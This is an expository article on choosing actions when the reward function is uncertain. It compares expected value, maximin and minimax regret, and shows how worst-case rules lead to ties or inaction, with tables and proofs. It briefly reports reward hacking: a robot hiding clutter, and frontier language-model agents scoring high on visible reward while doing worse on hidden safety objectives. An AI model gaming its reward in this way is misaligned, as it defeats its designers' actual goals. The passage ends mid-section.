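# Why worst-case choice over candidate reward functions ends in inaction or indifference

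## Choosing an action when the reward function is uncertain

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number that follows each action, and the reward function is the formula behind it: it assigns a score to every pairing of a situation with an action. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, give the example of a household robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. The agent's way of acting is its policy, which sets out, for every situation, the probability of each action. The value of a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from following it, with later rewards usually counting for less:

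$$V_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward function, $\pi$ is the policy, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the situation and action at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how fast later rewards lose weight. Once someone has settled on $r$, the remaining task is to find the policy with the highest value.

Often nobody can settle on $r$. The agent then has to act with a candidate set, which contains several candidate reward functions, any of which might be correct. Statisticians have had rules for this kind of choice since the 1930s. The most cautious rule, maximin, scores each option by its lowest value under any candidate in the set. An agent that follows it can end up unable to choose between its options, or with doing nothing as its only choice.

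### Why more than one candidate remains

Reward functions are hard to write down. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, gave three reasons. The user has to turn loose preferences into exact numbers, which people find extremely difficult, and has to do this for every state and every action. People also tend to confuse immediate reward with long-term value, since a state may look good only because it leads to other good states.

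Errors in a reward function matter because a capable agent pursues the reward as written. Suppose the designer of the household robot wants a clean house with everything where it belongs, and writes a reward for reducing visible clutter. The robot can collect that reward by hiding things under tables and in the wrong cabinets. Dharna and colleagues gathered 26 surprising cases from across machine learning, and in many of them the system satisfied its reward as written without doing what its designers intended. The problem persists in more capable models. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that frontier models, with no training on the task, scored high on the reward they could observe but did worse on safety objectives hidden from them. Such cases give a designer reason to treat "less visible clutter" as one candidate reward among several.

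The obvious alternative is to learn the reward function from people, by watching what they do or asking which of two outcomes they prefer. This narrows the set of candidates but doesn't reduce it to one. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes how much ambiguity each kind of data leaves. Nearly every kind leaves some, even with infinite data. For example, no number of demonstrations can distinguish two reward functions that lead an expert to behave identically.

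Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives the exact form of the gap for a standard model in which the expert usually, though not always, picks the better action. Take any function $\Phi$ of the current state and build a new reward function from the old one:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)+\Phi(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Over a whole run the added terms cancel in sequence, because the amount subtracted for the next state comes back at the following step, and only $\Phi$ of the starting state is left. Since every policy from that start gains the same amount, the expert acts as before. In this model two reward functions produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ by a term of this kind. Asking people for comparisons, the usual way of tuning chatbots, has limits of its own. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*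 (2026), comparisons reveal only differences in reward, and only for the sorts of outcome that people have compared.

Much of this ambiguity is harmless. Skalse and colleagues note that if the agent will act in the same environment that produced the data, then for most kinds of data, every reward function that fits will also yield an optimal policy. But they prove that if rewards can depend on the state an action leads to, a reward function can match the true one perfectly in training and still take any expected values wherever a new environment behaves differently. Real data sets are also finite, and human demonstrators make mistakes that the learning algorithm's assumptions don't cover. Candidate reward functions that match on everything seen so far can therefore favor different actions next, so the agent needs a rule for choosing among them.

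### Expected value, maximin and minimax regret

$\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidate reward functions, and $V_r(a)$ is the value of option $a$ under candidate $r$. An option can be a single action or a whole policy. Switching candidates can change an option's value but not what the agent does when it takes that option. Regan and Boutilier make this clear by describing a policy through its visitation frequencies, the discounted rates at which it visits each state-action pair. A policy's value is the sum of each frequency times the matching reward, so switching candidates changes the rewards but not the frequencies.

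The usual approach starts from a prior, a probability $p(r)$ for each candidate, and picks the option with the highest average:

$$\max_a \sum_{r\in\mathcal{R}} p(r)\,V_r(a)$$

A candidate with a probability of one in a thousand gets a thousandth of the weight. The designer has to supply those probabilities, though, and may have no good basis for them. Maximin does without:

$$\max_a \min_{r\in\mathcal{R}} V_r(a)$$

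The worst-case rule scores each option by its value under the candidate reward function where it does worst, then picks the option with the highest score. The agent chooses as if an opponent would see its choice and then pick the reward function that gives that choice the lowest value. The rule doesn't use probabilities, so a far-fetched candidate in the set counts as much as a likely one.

The other worst-case rule measures each option against what was achievable. The regret of option $a$ under candidate $r$ is the value of the best available option minus the value of $a$:

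$$\mathrm{Reg}_r(a)=\max_b V_r(b)-V_r(a)$$

Regret is zero for the best option under that candidate and positive for anything worse. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest:

$$\min_a \max_{r\in\mathcal{R}} \mathrm{Reg}_r(a)$$

Both worst-case rules come from statistics. *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011) traces the first to Abraham Wald, who proposed in 1939 that a statistician without prior probabilities should make the greatest expected loss as small as possible. By 1945 Wald was describing the problem as a game against Nature, and his 1950 book *Statistical Decision Functions* set out the full theory. He granted that Nature can hardly want the statistician to lose, but thought it not unreasonable to act as though it did. Because Wald counted losses, his rule is called minimax; the same rule stated in terms of gains is called maximin. The second rule came from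 Leonard J. Savage, who had worked with Wald in a wartime research group at Columbia University. In *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), Savage reviewed Wald's book and redefined loss as the shortfall from the best one could have done in the true state of the world. He thought the rule was far too pessimistic without this correction, and complained that it could leave a person unmoved by any amount of evidence.

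Savage was lukewarm about his own minimax regret rule. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (first published in 1954), Savage (1972) says that Wald had more than foreshadowed the idea, and he resists the name "regret" as too emotional. By the preface to the 1972 edition, he was listing minimax rules among the ill-founded devices of the statistics he had grown up with. Later researchers have still used the regret criterion. Regan and Boutilier applied it to uncertain reward functions, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies it as a training objective in place of expected value.

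One of Savage's examples shows how maximin and minimax regret differ. A person can accept or decline an even-money bet of one unit on some event. Declining is worth 0 whatever happens, and betting is worth 1 or −1. Under maximin the person declines, because the worst value is 0 for declining and −1 for betting. Under minimax regret the two choices tie, since a losing bet leaves the person 1 worse off than declining, and declining leaves them 1 worse off than a winning bet. Flipping a fair coin to decide is better than either choice under this rule, because it lowers the expected regret to ½ whether or not the event occurs.

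Neither answer depends on how likely the event is. Savage showed how strange that can be with an even-money bet, offered in 1954, on whether the internal combustion engine would be obsolete in American cars by 1970. Minimax regret again leads to the coin flip, even though Savage assumed his readers would consider a bet against obsolescence a sound investment.

Declining the bet is a null action, the option designated as doing nothing. For a machine, the null action might be shutting down, staying in place or keeping things as they are.

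### Why the zero and the scale are conventions

Wald and Savage dealt with unknown facts, such as whether a coin is a penny or a dime. They scored every outcome with a single person's utility, so a loss of 10 in one state of the world was ten times as large as a loss of 1 in another. When the reward function itself is unknown, the candidates have no common scale, so a point under one may not be worth the same as a point under another.

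An agent with a single candidate reward function makes the same choices if every value $V$ is replaced by $cV+k$, where $c$ is any positive number and $k$ is any number. If $V(a)$ is larger than $V(b)$, then $cV(a)+k$ is larger than $cV(b)+k$. The same holds for gambles, because the average of the new values is $c$ times the average of the old ones, plus $k$. Nobody could therefore work out $c$ or $k$ from the agent's choices. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and different degrees, but the warmer of two days is the same on both scales.

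Skalse and colleagues prove that even complete knowledge of someone's preferences among gambles over whole courses of events cannot rule out positive rescaling of the reward function, or changes that shift every total by the same amount. The same ambiguity affects reward models trained on human comparisons. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that, in a model that estimates both an average reward and the spread around it, shifting the rewards or scaling the average and spread together leaves every predicted preference unchanged. Determining both quantities required extra information from people, who judged each response against two fixed thresholds.

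The constant $k$ must be the same for every option, so it is added to the value of a whole option rather than to the reward at each time step. Adding one point per step would favor longer runs, because an agent that shuts down early would miss the points it could collect by continuing.

No data can reveal the zero point of a reward function, so researchers choose one. Econometricians who infer people's preferences from their decisions often pick one action as an anchor and set its reward to zero in every state. In a well-known model of when to replace a bus engine, the anchor is replacement, and the modeller specifies its payoff in advance. Kang stresses that the anchor is a normalization and not a restriction, because it fixes where the numbers start without ruling out any preferences.

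Giving the null action a value of zero under every candidate reward function applies the same device to whole options. It makes the null action the reference point, the outcome whose value is the same under every candidate. The choice of reference point does not affect how any single candidate ranks the options, but it can change which option maximin selects, because maximin compares values across candidates.

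### Three options and three candidates

A small table shows how the rules differ. The agent must choose outright among two actions, A and B, and the null action N. The candidate set contains three reward functions, and each table entry is the value of an option under one of them.

| Option | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | $r_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | −100 |
| B | 5 | 6 | −100 |
| N (null) | 0 | 0 | −100 |

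Under $r_1$ and $r_2$, both A and B are better than doing nothing, with A better under $r_1$ and B better under $r_2$. Under $r_3$, something terrible happens whatever the agent does, even if it shuts down. The −100 is on $r_3$'s own scale. Every option has the same value under $r_3$, so adding 100 to the whole column would turn it into zeros without changing any preference.

What should the agent do if it maximizes expected value, follows maximin, or follows minimax regret? With only $r_1$ and $r_2$ in the set, few people would seriously consider N. It is less clear whether adding $r_3$ should make any difference, since it gives no reason to prefer one option to another, or whether it should matter that its column contains −100 rather than −5.

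An agent that applies maximin to a set of reward functions like this one can have no reason to act. This may be a flaw, since the agent gives up gains that acting would bring under both $r_1$ and $r_2$, or it may be safe, if a machine should stop when its designers' goals are uncertain.

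## How maximin comes to tie all options or select doing nothing

Each of the three options in the table has a lowest value of −100, so maximin ranks them equally. Their values under $r_1$ and $r_2$ have no influence, because every option has its lowest value under $r_3$. A fourth option worth −99 under $r_1$ and $r_2$ would tie with the others if it were also worth −100 under $r_3$. Choosing at random doesn't improve the worst case, since any lottery over the options is worth −100 under $r_3$.

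Maximin ties all options whenever every row has the same minimum. A single candidate can cause this, as $r_3$ does, by giving every option the same value when no other candidate gives any option a lower one. Several candidates can also cause it together. If rewards cannot go below −100 and each option gets −100 under at least one candidate, then every option has a worst value of −100, even if no single candidate gives them all the same value. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes a planner who knows only a range for the average outcome of each of two treatments. Maximin selects the treatment with the higher lower bound. If the lower bounds are equal, the treatments tie, however far apart the upper bounds are.

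A small change in value can break such a tie. If A's value under $r_3$ rises from −100 to −99.9, maximin picks A. When one candidate reward function gives every option a far lower value than the other candidates do, it determines every option's minimum. Maximin then picks the option with the highest value under that function, however small the margin.

Adding 200 to the whole $r_3$ column changes no candidate reward function's preferences, but the row minima become 2 for A, 5 for B and 0 for N, so maximin picks B. Adding 100 or less preserves the three-way tie. Adding more than 100 but no more than 102 leaves A and B tied ahead of N, and adding more than 102 makes B the only choice.

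The constant does not change the choice of an agent that maximizes expected value, because it raises every option's average by the same amount. It does not change the minimax regret choice either, because it cancels when one value is subtracted from another. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) warns of this difference in an appendix on planning. The robot in that paper treats the designer's reward function as evidence about the true one, samples several reward functions that fit the evidence, and plans for the worst of them. Shifting the zero of the features that enter the reward can change which plan has the best worst-case reward, even though it does not change which has the best average reward.

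Changing the zero point of each reward function can even reverse a choice between two ordinary actions. *Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) considers an agent that has watched an expert take the top of two routes. The top route is worth 100 under one candidate reward function and 70 under the other, and the bottom route is worth 90 under both. Maximin picks the bottom route, whose worst value is 90. If the agent instead scores each route by its gain over the expert's, the top route scores 0 under both candidates and the bottom route scores −10 under the first and 20 under the second, so maximin picks the top route. Huang and colleagues prefer the bottom route because it guarantees more. Their argument assumes that a value of 90 means the same under both candidates, which preferences alone cannot establish.

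### When doing nothing is worth zero

If the null action must have a value of 0 under every candidate, constants can no longer be added freely. The $r_3$ column becomes all zeros, and the three options still tie, now at 0. A simple tie-breaker would rule out N, because A and B are better than N under $r_1$ and $r_2$ and no worse under $r_3$.

The tie-breaker no longer helps if the set contains a candidate that slightly prefers inaction. Replace $r_3$ with $r_4$, under which either action does a little harm:

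| Option | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | $r_4$ | Worst value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| B | 5 | 6 | −1 | −1 |
| N (null) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Maximin now picks N. The agent gives up a gain of 5 or 6 from B to avoid a loss of 1. Maximin would pick N even if the $r_4$ column were divided by a million, because −0.000001 is still below 0.

The general condition is easiest to state in terms of gains over the null action:

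$$g_r(a)=V_r(a)-V_r(N)$$

N's gain is always 0, and an action's score is its smallest gain under any candidate. With finitely many candidates, the agent therefore prefers an action to N only if its gain is positive under every candidate. If the smallest gain is 0, the action ties with N. If any gain is negative, the agent prefers N, however large the action's gains are under the other candidates. Adding candidates can lower an action's score but never raise it, so an agent that prefers N will still prefer it as the set grows.

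This test depends only on the sign of each gain, and multiplying a candidate's values by a positive number doesn't change any signs. The lack of a common scale therefore doesn't affect whether the agent acts. But it matters when several actions pass the test, because the agent then compares the sizes of their smallest gains.

*Inverse Reward Design* describes the same test for a choice between two actions. If one action has a value of 0 under every sampled reward function, the robot always takes it unless the other is better under all of them. The paper calls this clearly undesirable, because the zero is usually arbitrary. Yet it also considers a remedy that sets the value of the robot's starting state to 0 under every reward function. The robot then tends to stay put when its estimates vary widely, which the paper counts as an advantage. Some designs for low-impact AI adopt the same test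 on purpose.

*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) uses the strategy a company already has as the reference point. The reward function is known and the uncertainty is about how the environment responds, but the calculation is the same. The method looks for the policy with the largest worst-case gain over the current one, comparing the two under one hypothesis at a time. The more usual test requires the new policy's worst result to exceed the old policy's best result. Those results may come from different hypotheses, so when the uncertainty is large, the old policy can fail the test even when compared with itself.

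An agent that plans over many steps can also end up doing nothing if it takes the worst case separately at each step rather than over the whole plan. Suppose a plan has two steps, worth 3 and −1 under one candidate and −1 and 3 under another. The whole plan gains 2 under both candidates, so it beats doing nothing. But the worst case at each step is −1, for a total of −2, so an agent that evaluates the steps separately does nothing. In the experiments in *Inverse Reward Design*, the step-by-step method nevertheless protected the robot more robustly against unfamiliar terrain. The robot worked from a limited sample of reward functions. Taking the minimum over a whole route protects it only if a single sampled function captures the worst case for every type of terrain, while the step-by-step method can use a different function for each type.

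### Opposite candidates block every action

The candidate set need not be large for N to win. Let it contain a reward function $v$ and its negation $-v$, with N worth 0 under both. An action that gains 5 under $v$ loses 5 under $-v$, and an action that loses 5 under $v$ gains 5 under $-v$. The score of any action is therefore at most

$$\min\{v(a),-v(a)\}=-|v(a)|$$

which is never above 0. The best an action can do is tie with N, and only if $v$ is indifferent between the two. No further candidate can undo this.

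A designer who tries to assume very little can put opposite reward functions in the set without intending to. According to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), a person's behavior places no restriction on their reward function unless the observer also assumes something about how the person plans. Any behavior fits any reward function, given a suitable account of the person's mistakes. Someone who carefully carries mugs to the sink might want them whole, or might want them broken but always choose the actions that serve that goal worst. A set that allows every such explanation contains both $v$ and $-v$.

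Maximin can do badly even without a null action. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that no policy can be optimal for both a typical reward function and its inverse. It illustrates the wider conflict between candidates with two states and two reward functions, each rewarding a different state. The agent can do no better than alternate between the states, which loses half of the attainable value under each candidate.

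*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, by Syed and Schapire, shows how much the outcome of worst-case choice depends on knowing which features are good. Their apprentice watches an expert, then looks for the policy with the largest worst-case gain over the expert's. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the apprentice knows that no weight is negative, so more of any feature is never bad. In a driving simulator, the features were defined so that speed was good and collisions and leaving the road were bad. One expert drove slowly and tried to hit other cars, and had 2.23 collisions per second. An earlier algorithm, which matched the expert's features, had exactly the same collision rate. Syed and Schapire's apprentice drove at medium speed and had no collisions.

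Syed and Schapire recommend that a designer who is unsure whether a feature is good or bad include both the feature and its negation, and they note that the apprentice will then mimic the expert. Once every feature is paired with its negation, the apprentice's largest worst-case gain over the expert is zero. Any difference from the expert on a feature is a loss under either that feature or its negation, so the apprentice can avoid a loss only by matching the expert on every feature. If the null action replaces the expert as the baseline, the agent avoids doing anything that changes a feature, by the same argument.

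### When a randomized policy can beat doing nothing

So far the agent has had to pick a single option. It may do better if it can choose at random, set the probabilities itself, and score the lottery by its expected gain under each candidate. Petrik and colleagues give an example with two hypotheses. One action gains 1 over the current policy under the first hypothesis and 0 under the second, and another action gains 0 under the first and 1 under the second. Each action's smallest gain is 0, so neither guarantees an improvement. Choosing each with probability ½ gives an expected gain of ½ under both hypotheses.

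An exact test tells when no lottery can help. Suppose there are finitely many options and finitely many candidates, N has a gain of 0 under every candidate, and the agent may use any probabilities it likes. Then N is a maximin choice exactly when some set of probabilities $p(r)$ over the candidates makes N best in expectation:

$$\sum_r p(r)\,g_r(a)\le 0\quad\text{for every option } a$$

One half of the proof takes a few lines. Suppose such probabilities exist, and let the agent choose each option $a$ with probability $q(a)$. The lottery's smallest gain cannot exceed its average gain across the candidates, so

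$$\min_r\sum_a q(a)\,g_r(a)\;\le\;\sum_r p(r)\sum_a q(a)\,g_r(a)\;=\;\sum_a q(a)\sum_r p(r)\,g_r(a)\;\le\;0$$

No lottery scores above 0, which is N's score, so N is a maximin choice.

The other half uses John von Neumann's minimax theorem. It concerns games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and both may randomize. The theorem states that the outcome under best play is the same whichever player has to commit to a strategy first:

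$$\max_q\min_p\sum_{r,a}p(r)\,q(a)\,g_r(a)=\min_p\max_q\sum_{r,a}p(r)\,q(a)\,g_r(a)$$

On the left side, the agent commits first, and an opponent then picks the probabilities over candidates that are worst for the agent. An average is never lower than its smallest term, so the opponent can do no better than to put all the probability on the worst candidate, and the left side is the ordinary maximin score. If N is a maximin choice, that score is 0. The right side is then also 0, so there are probabilities under which no option has a positive average gain, as the test requires.

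To apply the test, suppose one action gains 1 under the first candidate and −2 under the second, while another gains −2 and 1. If the candidates are equally probable, each action has an average gain of −½, so N is best in expectation and no lottery can beat it. A coin flip between the actions, for instance, gains −½ under both candidates. Now suppose the actions gain (2, −1) and (−1, 2) instead. Each still loses under one candidate, so an agent restricted to single actions does nothing, but a coin flip between them gains ½ under both. No probabilities over the candidates make N best in expectation, because the first action has a positive average gain whenever the first candidate's probability is above one third, and the second action does whenever that probability is below two thirds.

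Game theorists know this result as the Wald–Pearce lemma. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (de Oliveira and Lamba, 2025) gives a version in which an action that is not the best response to any belief is one that some lottery beats in every state of the world. The paper illustrates it with a firm that can bet on one of two technologies, for a payoff of 5 if it guesses right and 3 if it guesses wrong. Either bet guarantees only 3, but choosing between them with a coin flip guarantees 4 in expectation. If waiting always yields less than 4, no belief about the technologies can justify it.

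In the running example with $r_4$, a lottery cannot improve on N. Putting all the probability on $r_4$ makes N best, so N passes the test. N also passes for an opposite pair, because equal probabilities on $v$ and $-v$ make every gain average to zero, though other options may then tie with N. N is the only maximin choice exactly when some probabilities over the candidates make every other option strictly worse than N. This follows from a result in *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention* (2023) that some belief makes an action the unique best response unless a lottery over the other actions does at least as well in every case.

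Randomizing helps only when different actions do badly under different candidates. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, the planner may split the population between two treatments, but maximin still assigns everyone the treatment whose worst possible outcome is better. Under the planner's bounds, both treatments could perform at their worst at the same time, and then moving people to the other treatment would make the result worse.

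A lottery also offers a weaker guarantee than a single action that beats N under every candidate, because it covers only the average gain before the lottery is drawn. In the example with gains of (2, −1) and (−1, 2), whichever action the coin flip selects is worse than doing nothing under one of the candidates. A designer who wants every action the agent takes to be acceptable under every candidate has to apply the stricter test for single actions.

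With infinitely many candidates, the result needs extra conditions. For example, an action might gain 1 under the first candidate, ½ under the second, ⅓ under the third and so on. It beats N under every candidate, but the gains get arbitrarily close to 0, so its worst-case score is 0 and it ties with N. Yet no probabilities over the candidates make N best, because the average gain is always positive. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024), which concerns tuning language models on human preferences, uses a minimax theorem for infinite sets that Ky Fan published in 1953. Among other conditions, the set of reward functions must be compact, which rules out a sequence of candidates that approaches a limit outside the set, and the value must vary continuously with the reward function.

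### How the number of candidates matters

A larger candidate set gives a single action more chances to fail. Suppose the agent has 1,000 actions, and each is as likely as not to beat N under each candidate, independently of everything else. An action passes $k$ candidates with probability $2^{-k}$, so the probability that at least one of the 1,000 passes is

$$1-(1-2^{-k})^{1000}$$

| Candidates | Expected number of actions that pass | Chance that at least one passes |
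|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | almost 100% |
| 10 | 0.98 | 62% |
| 15 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.1% |

Each new candidate halves the expected number of passing actions, so the agent needs twice as many actions to keep that number the same. With 20 candidates, it would need about 727,000 actions for an even chance that at least one passes.

These figures apply to an agent that must pick a single action. If it can randomize, and gains and losses of the same size are equally likely, then with 1,000 actions and 20 candidates, some lottery over the actions almost certainly beats N under every candidate. N is a maximin choice only if some assignment of probabilities to the candidates gives all 1,000 actions an average gain of zero or less. For any given assignment, the chance of that is about 1 in $2^{1000}$, or roughly 1 in $10^{301}$. There are infinitely many assignments, but with 20 candidates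 they can produce only about $10^{40}$ different patterns of positive and negative averages, so the chance that any of them meets this condition is still negligible. The result could change if losses tended to be larger than gains, as in the example with gains of (1, −2) and (−2, 1).

Independence is also an unrealistic assumption. Candidate reward functions usually have to fit the same evidence, so they tend to agree about many actions. If all 20 agreed perfectly, they would count as one candidate, and about 500 of the 1,000 actions would pass, whereas no action passes if even two candidates are exact opposites. How much the candidates disagree about the available actions therefore matters more than how many candidates there are. Similar actions aren't independent either. A thousand ways of carrying a mug to the sink may all fail under the same candidate, in which case they give the agent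 little more chance of finding an action that passes than one would.

Designers can influence how much the candidate reward functions disagree by choosing which ones to admit. Huang and colleagues admit every reward function under which the expert's policy scores within a chosen margin of the best policy, so a larger margin widens the set. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that plans for the worst case across a set of models of the world. A single parameter sets how many models the agent considers and therefore how pessimistic it is.

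### A theorem about ignoring the data

Economists have found both kinds of collapse in a problem where the decision maker has data. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2025) considers a policy maker who must decide whether to adopt a new policy or keep the status quo. Which is better may be unclear even with a very large sample. An unknown state of the world $\theta$ determines the welfare from the status quo, $W(0,\theta)$, and from the new policy, $W(1,\theta)$. The difference, $U(\theta)=W(1,\theta)-W(0,\theta)$, is positive when the new policy is better. The states play the same role here as the candidate reward functions did earlier.

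The policy maker commits in advance to a decision rule $d$, which maps every possible data set to the share of the population that will get the new policy. Maximin scores a rule by its expected welfare in the worst state. The theorem assumes that the new policy fails to improve welfare in at least one state, and that the status quo's worst case is just as bad when attention is restricted to such states:

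$$\inf_{\theta}W(0,\theta)=\inf_{\theta:\,U(\theta)\le 0}W(0,\theta)$$

Here "inf" means the greatest lower bound, which is the minimum if there is one. Under this condition, keeping the status quo regardless of the data is a maximin choice.

The proof is short. The expected welfare of any rule in state $\theta$ is

$$W(0,\theta)+U(\theta)\,\mathbb{E}_\theta[d]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\theta[d]$ is the average share that gets the new policy in that state. In states where $U(\theta)\le 0$, the second term is zero or negative, so no rule does better than the status quo. The worst case of any rule is therefore no higher than the status quo's worst case in those states. By the condition, that equals the status quo's worst case overall, which the policy maker secures by never adopting the new policy.

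The condition fails if the status quo has its lowest value in a state where the new policy would help. Suppose the status quo is worth −10 in one state and 0 in another, while the new policy is worth −5 in the first and −1 in the second. The status quo's worst value is −10 overall but 0 among states where the new policy does not help. Maximin then favors the new policy, whose worst value is −5. However, the condition always holds when the status quo is worth 0 in every state. The economist Charles Manski studied this case in 2004, and it corresponds to giving the null action a value of 0 under every candidate reward function.

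In one of the paper's examples, a government has estimates of a policy's effect in other countries. The example assumes that countries with similar characteristics see similar effects, and it sets the value of not adopting the policy at 0. Maximin never adopts the policy, however good the results in the most similar country. Because the estimates contain normally distributed noise, any set of estimates could appear even when the policy is harmful at home. Any rule that adopts the policy in response to good results will therefore sometimes adopt it when it does harm, so the rule's worst-case score falls below 0. This makes precise Savage's complaint that maximin could leave a person unmoved by any amount of evidence.

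Maximin can collapse in two ways, according to a footnote in the paper. If the value of the status quo is known, keeping the status quo may be the only maximin choice. If the values of the status quo and the new policy are both unknown and could both be arbitrarily bad, every decision rule is typically a maximin choice, including one that adopts the policy only when the data look bad.

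## The case for comparing options by regret

In the original table, every option's maximin score is −100 because of $r_3$. Supporters of regret object that if no option would have turned out better under $r_3$, then $r_3$ is no reason to mark any of them down. Regan and Boutilier state this principle for policies: a policy is penalized under a reward function only if another policy has a higher value under that function.

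The best available values are 8 under $r_1$, 6 under $r_2$ and −100 under $r_3$. Subtracting each option's value from the best one in its column gives the regrets:

| Option | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | $r_3$ | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| N (null) | 8 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

The $r_3$ column is now all zeros. B has the smallest maximum regret, so the agent picks B, as it would if the set contained only $r_1$ and $r_2$. An agent that can randomize does better by choosing A with probability 3/7 and B with probability 4/7. Its expected regret is then 12/7, or about 1.7, under both $r_1$ and $r_2$.

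B's score of 3 also means that, whichever of the three candidates is correct, no other option would have done more than 3 better. Savage based his own defense of the rule on this kind of guarantee. He imagined someone urging him to choose differently because of long experience or a broker's tip. He could answer that he would lose at most a known amount by his own choice, but might lose many times more by the alternative. He found this argument persuasive when the guaranteed maximum was small compared with the possible losses from other serious options.

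### Why added constants drop out

Suppose someone adds a constant $k_r$ to the value of every option under candidate $r$, with a different constant for each candidate. The regret of option $a$ becomes

$$\max_b\,[V_r(b)+k_r]-[V_r(a)+k_r]=\max_b V_r(b)-V_r(a)=\mathrm{Reg}_r(a)$$

The constant cancels, so neither the regrets nor the choice changes. Adding 200 to the $r_3$ column changed the maximin result, but the minimax regret choice is B before and after. The designer therefore doesn't have to decide where to set each candidate's zero point.

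A puzzle from Savage shows how much this can matter. A person faces three coins, which are either two dimes and a penny or two pennies and a dime, and has to guess which. A wrong guess costs 8, and looking at one of the coins first costs 1. Whatever the guess, the person also pays a tax of 10 if there is only one penny or receives a bonus of 20 if there is only one dime.

The tax and the bonus don't depend on the guess, so they cancel out of the regrets. The minimax regret choice is then the sensible one, which is to pick a coin at random, look at it, and guess that the odd coin is of the other kind. This guess is wrong one time in three, so the expected regret is 1 + 8/3, or 3⅔, compared with 4 for guessing by a coin toss without looking.

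Maximin gives a different answer. If the odd coin is a penny, the person can get at most −10, and can be sure of getting at least that only by guessing "penny" without looking. Maximin therefore selects this guess because of a tax that the guess can't change.

Minimax regret makes the same choice as maximin on a table where each column is shifted so that its best entry is 0. Each entry in the shifted table is the negative of a regret. The $r_1$ column, for example, becomes 0, −3 and −8. The shift changes the reference point from the null action to the best available option, which may differ from one candidate reward function to another.

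### How regret weighs a danger

Under $r_4$, A and B each do a harm of 1, which was enough for maximin to select N. The regrets under $r_4$ are 1 for A, 1 for B and 0 for N. These are too small to change the largest regrets, which remain 4 for A, 3 for B and 8 for N, so the agent picks B, which has the smallest.

If the harm under $r_4$ is 100 instead, A and B each have a regret of 100, and N wins with 8. More generally, let acting do a harm of $L$:

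| Harm $L$ under $r_4$ | Minimax regret choice | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0, less than 4 | B | N |
| 4 or more, less than 8 | A and B tie | N |
| Exactly 8 | All three tie | N |
| More than 8 | N | N |

Maximin rules out acting if any harm is possible, while minimax regret rules it out only if the possible harm exceeds 8, the most the agent could forgo by doing nothing.

In this example, an agent that minimizes its largest expected regret and can randomize always keeps some chance of choosing A. With a harm of 100, its best lottery is to choose A with probability 2/27, about 7%, and N otherwise. This lowers its largest expected regret from 8 to about 7.4. Even if the harm were a million, it would still choose A about once in 125,000 times. A designer who wants the agent never to risk that harm would have to forbid lotteries or use another rule.

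All of these thresholds assume that the candidates share a scale. But the columns (−1, −1, 0) and (−100, −100, 0) express the same preferences, and minimax regret picks B with the first and N with the second. Rescaling can also change the choice between A and B. Doubling the $r_1$ column of the original table raises B's largest regret from 3 to 6 while A's stays at 4, so the agent picks A. Puppe and Schlag (2006) point out in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* that regret uses only differences within each state of the world but still requires comparability across states.

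With $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_4$, the options tie again if we try to fix this by rescaling every candidate so that its worst option is worth 0 and its best is worth 1. A and B are the worst options under $r_4$, and N is the worst under $r_1$, so each of the three has a largest regret of 1. The same happens in any table where every option is worst under some candidate.

Opposite candidates also remain difficult for minimax regret. An action worth 5 under $v$ and −5 under $-v$ has a regret of 5 under $-v$, and N has a regret of 5 under $v$. Minimax regret therefore ranks the two equally, whereas maximin selects N. If the agent also has the reverse action, worth −5 under $v$ and 5 under $-v$, minimax regret selects N as well, because each action has a regret of 10 under one candidate and N's regret is never more than 5.

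Regret also fails to separate options when each one risks its own disaster:

| Option | $r_5$ | $r_6$ | $r_7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −100 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −100 | 0 |
| N (null) | 0 | 0 | −100 |

Here the agent could avoid any one of the disasters by choosing differently, so each option's largest regret is 100 and all three tie. Putting $r_1$ and $r_2$ back in the set wouldn't break the tie, because no regret under them exceeds 8. Giving each option a probability of one third lowers the largest expected regret to 33⅓, but this improves the worst case under maximin by just as much. Comparing options by regret therefore removes the tie caused by an unavoidable disaster, but not the tie that arises when every option has its own danger.

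### Milnor's axioms and the cost of an added option

The mathematician John Milnor compared the two rules in *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951), a RAND Corporation memorandum that appeared in a book in 1954. He listed properties that a good rule might have and worked out which rules have them. Maximin and minimax regret share many of these properties. Both rank all the options in a given set without cycles, and both rank one option above another if it is better under every candidate. Neither ranking changes if the candidates are listed in a different order or if one is listed twice.

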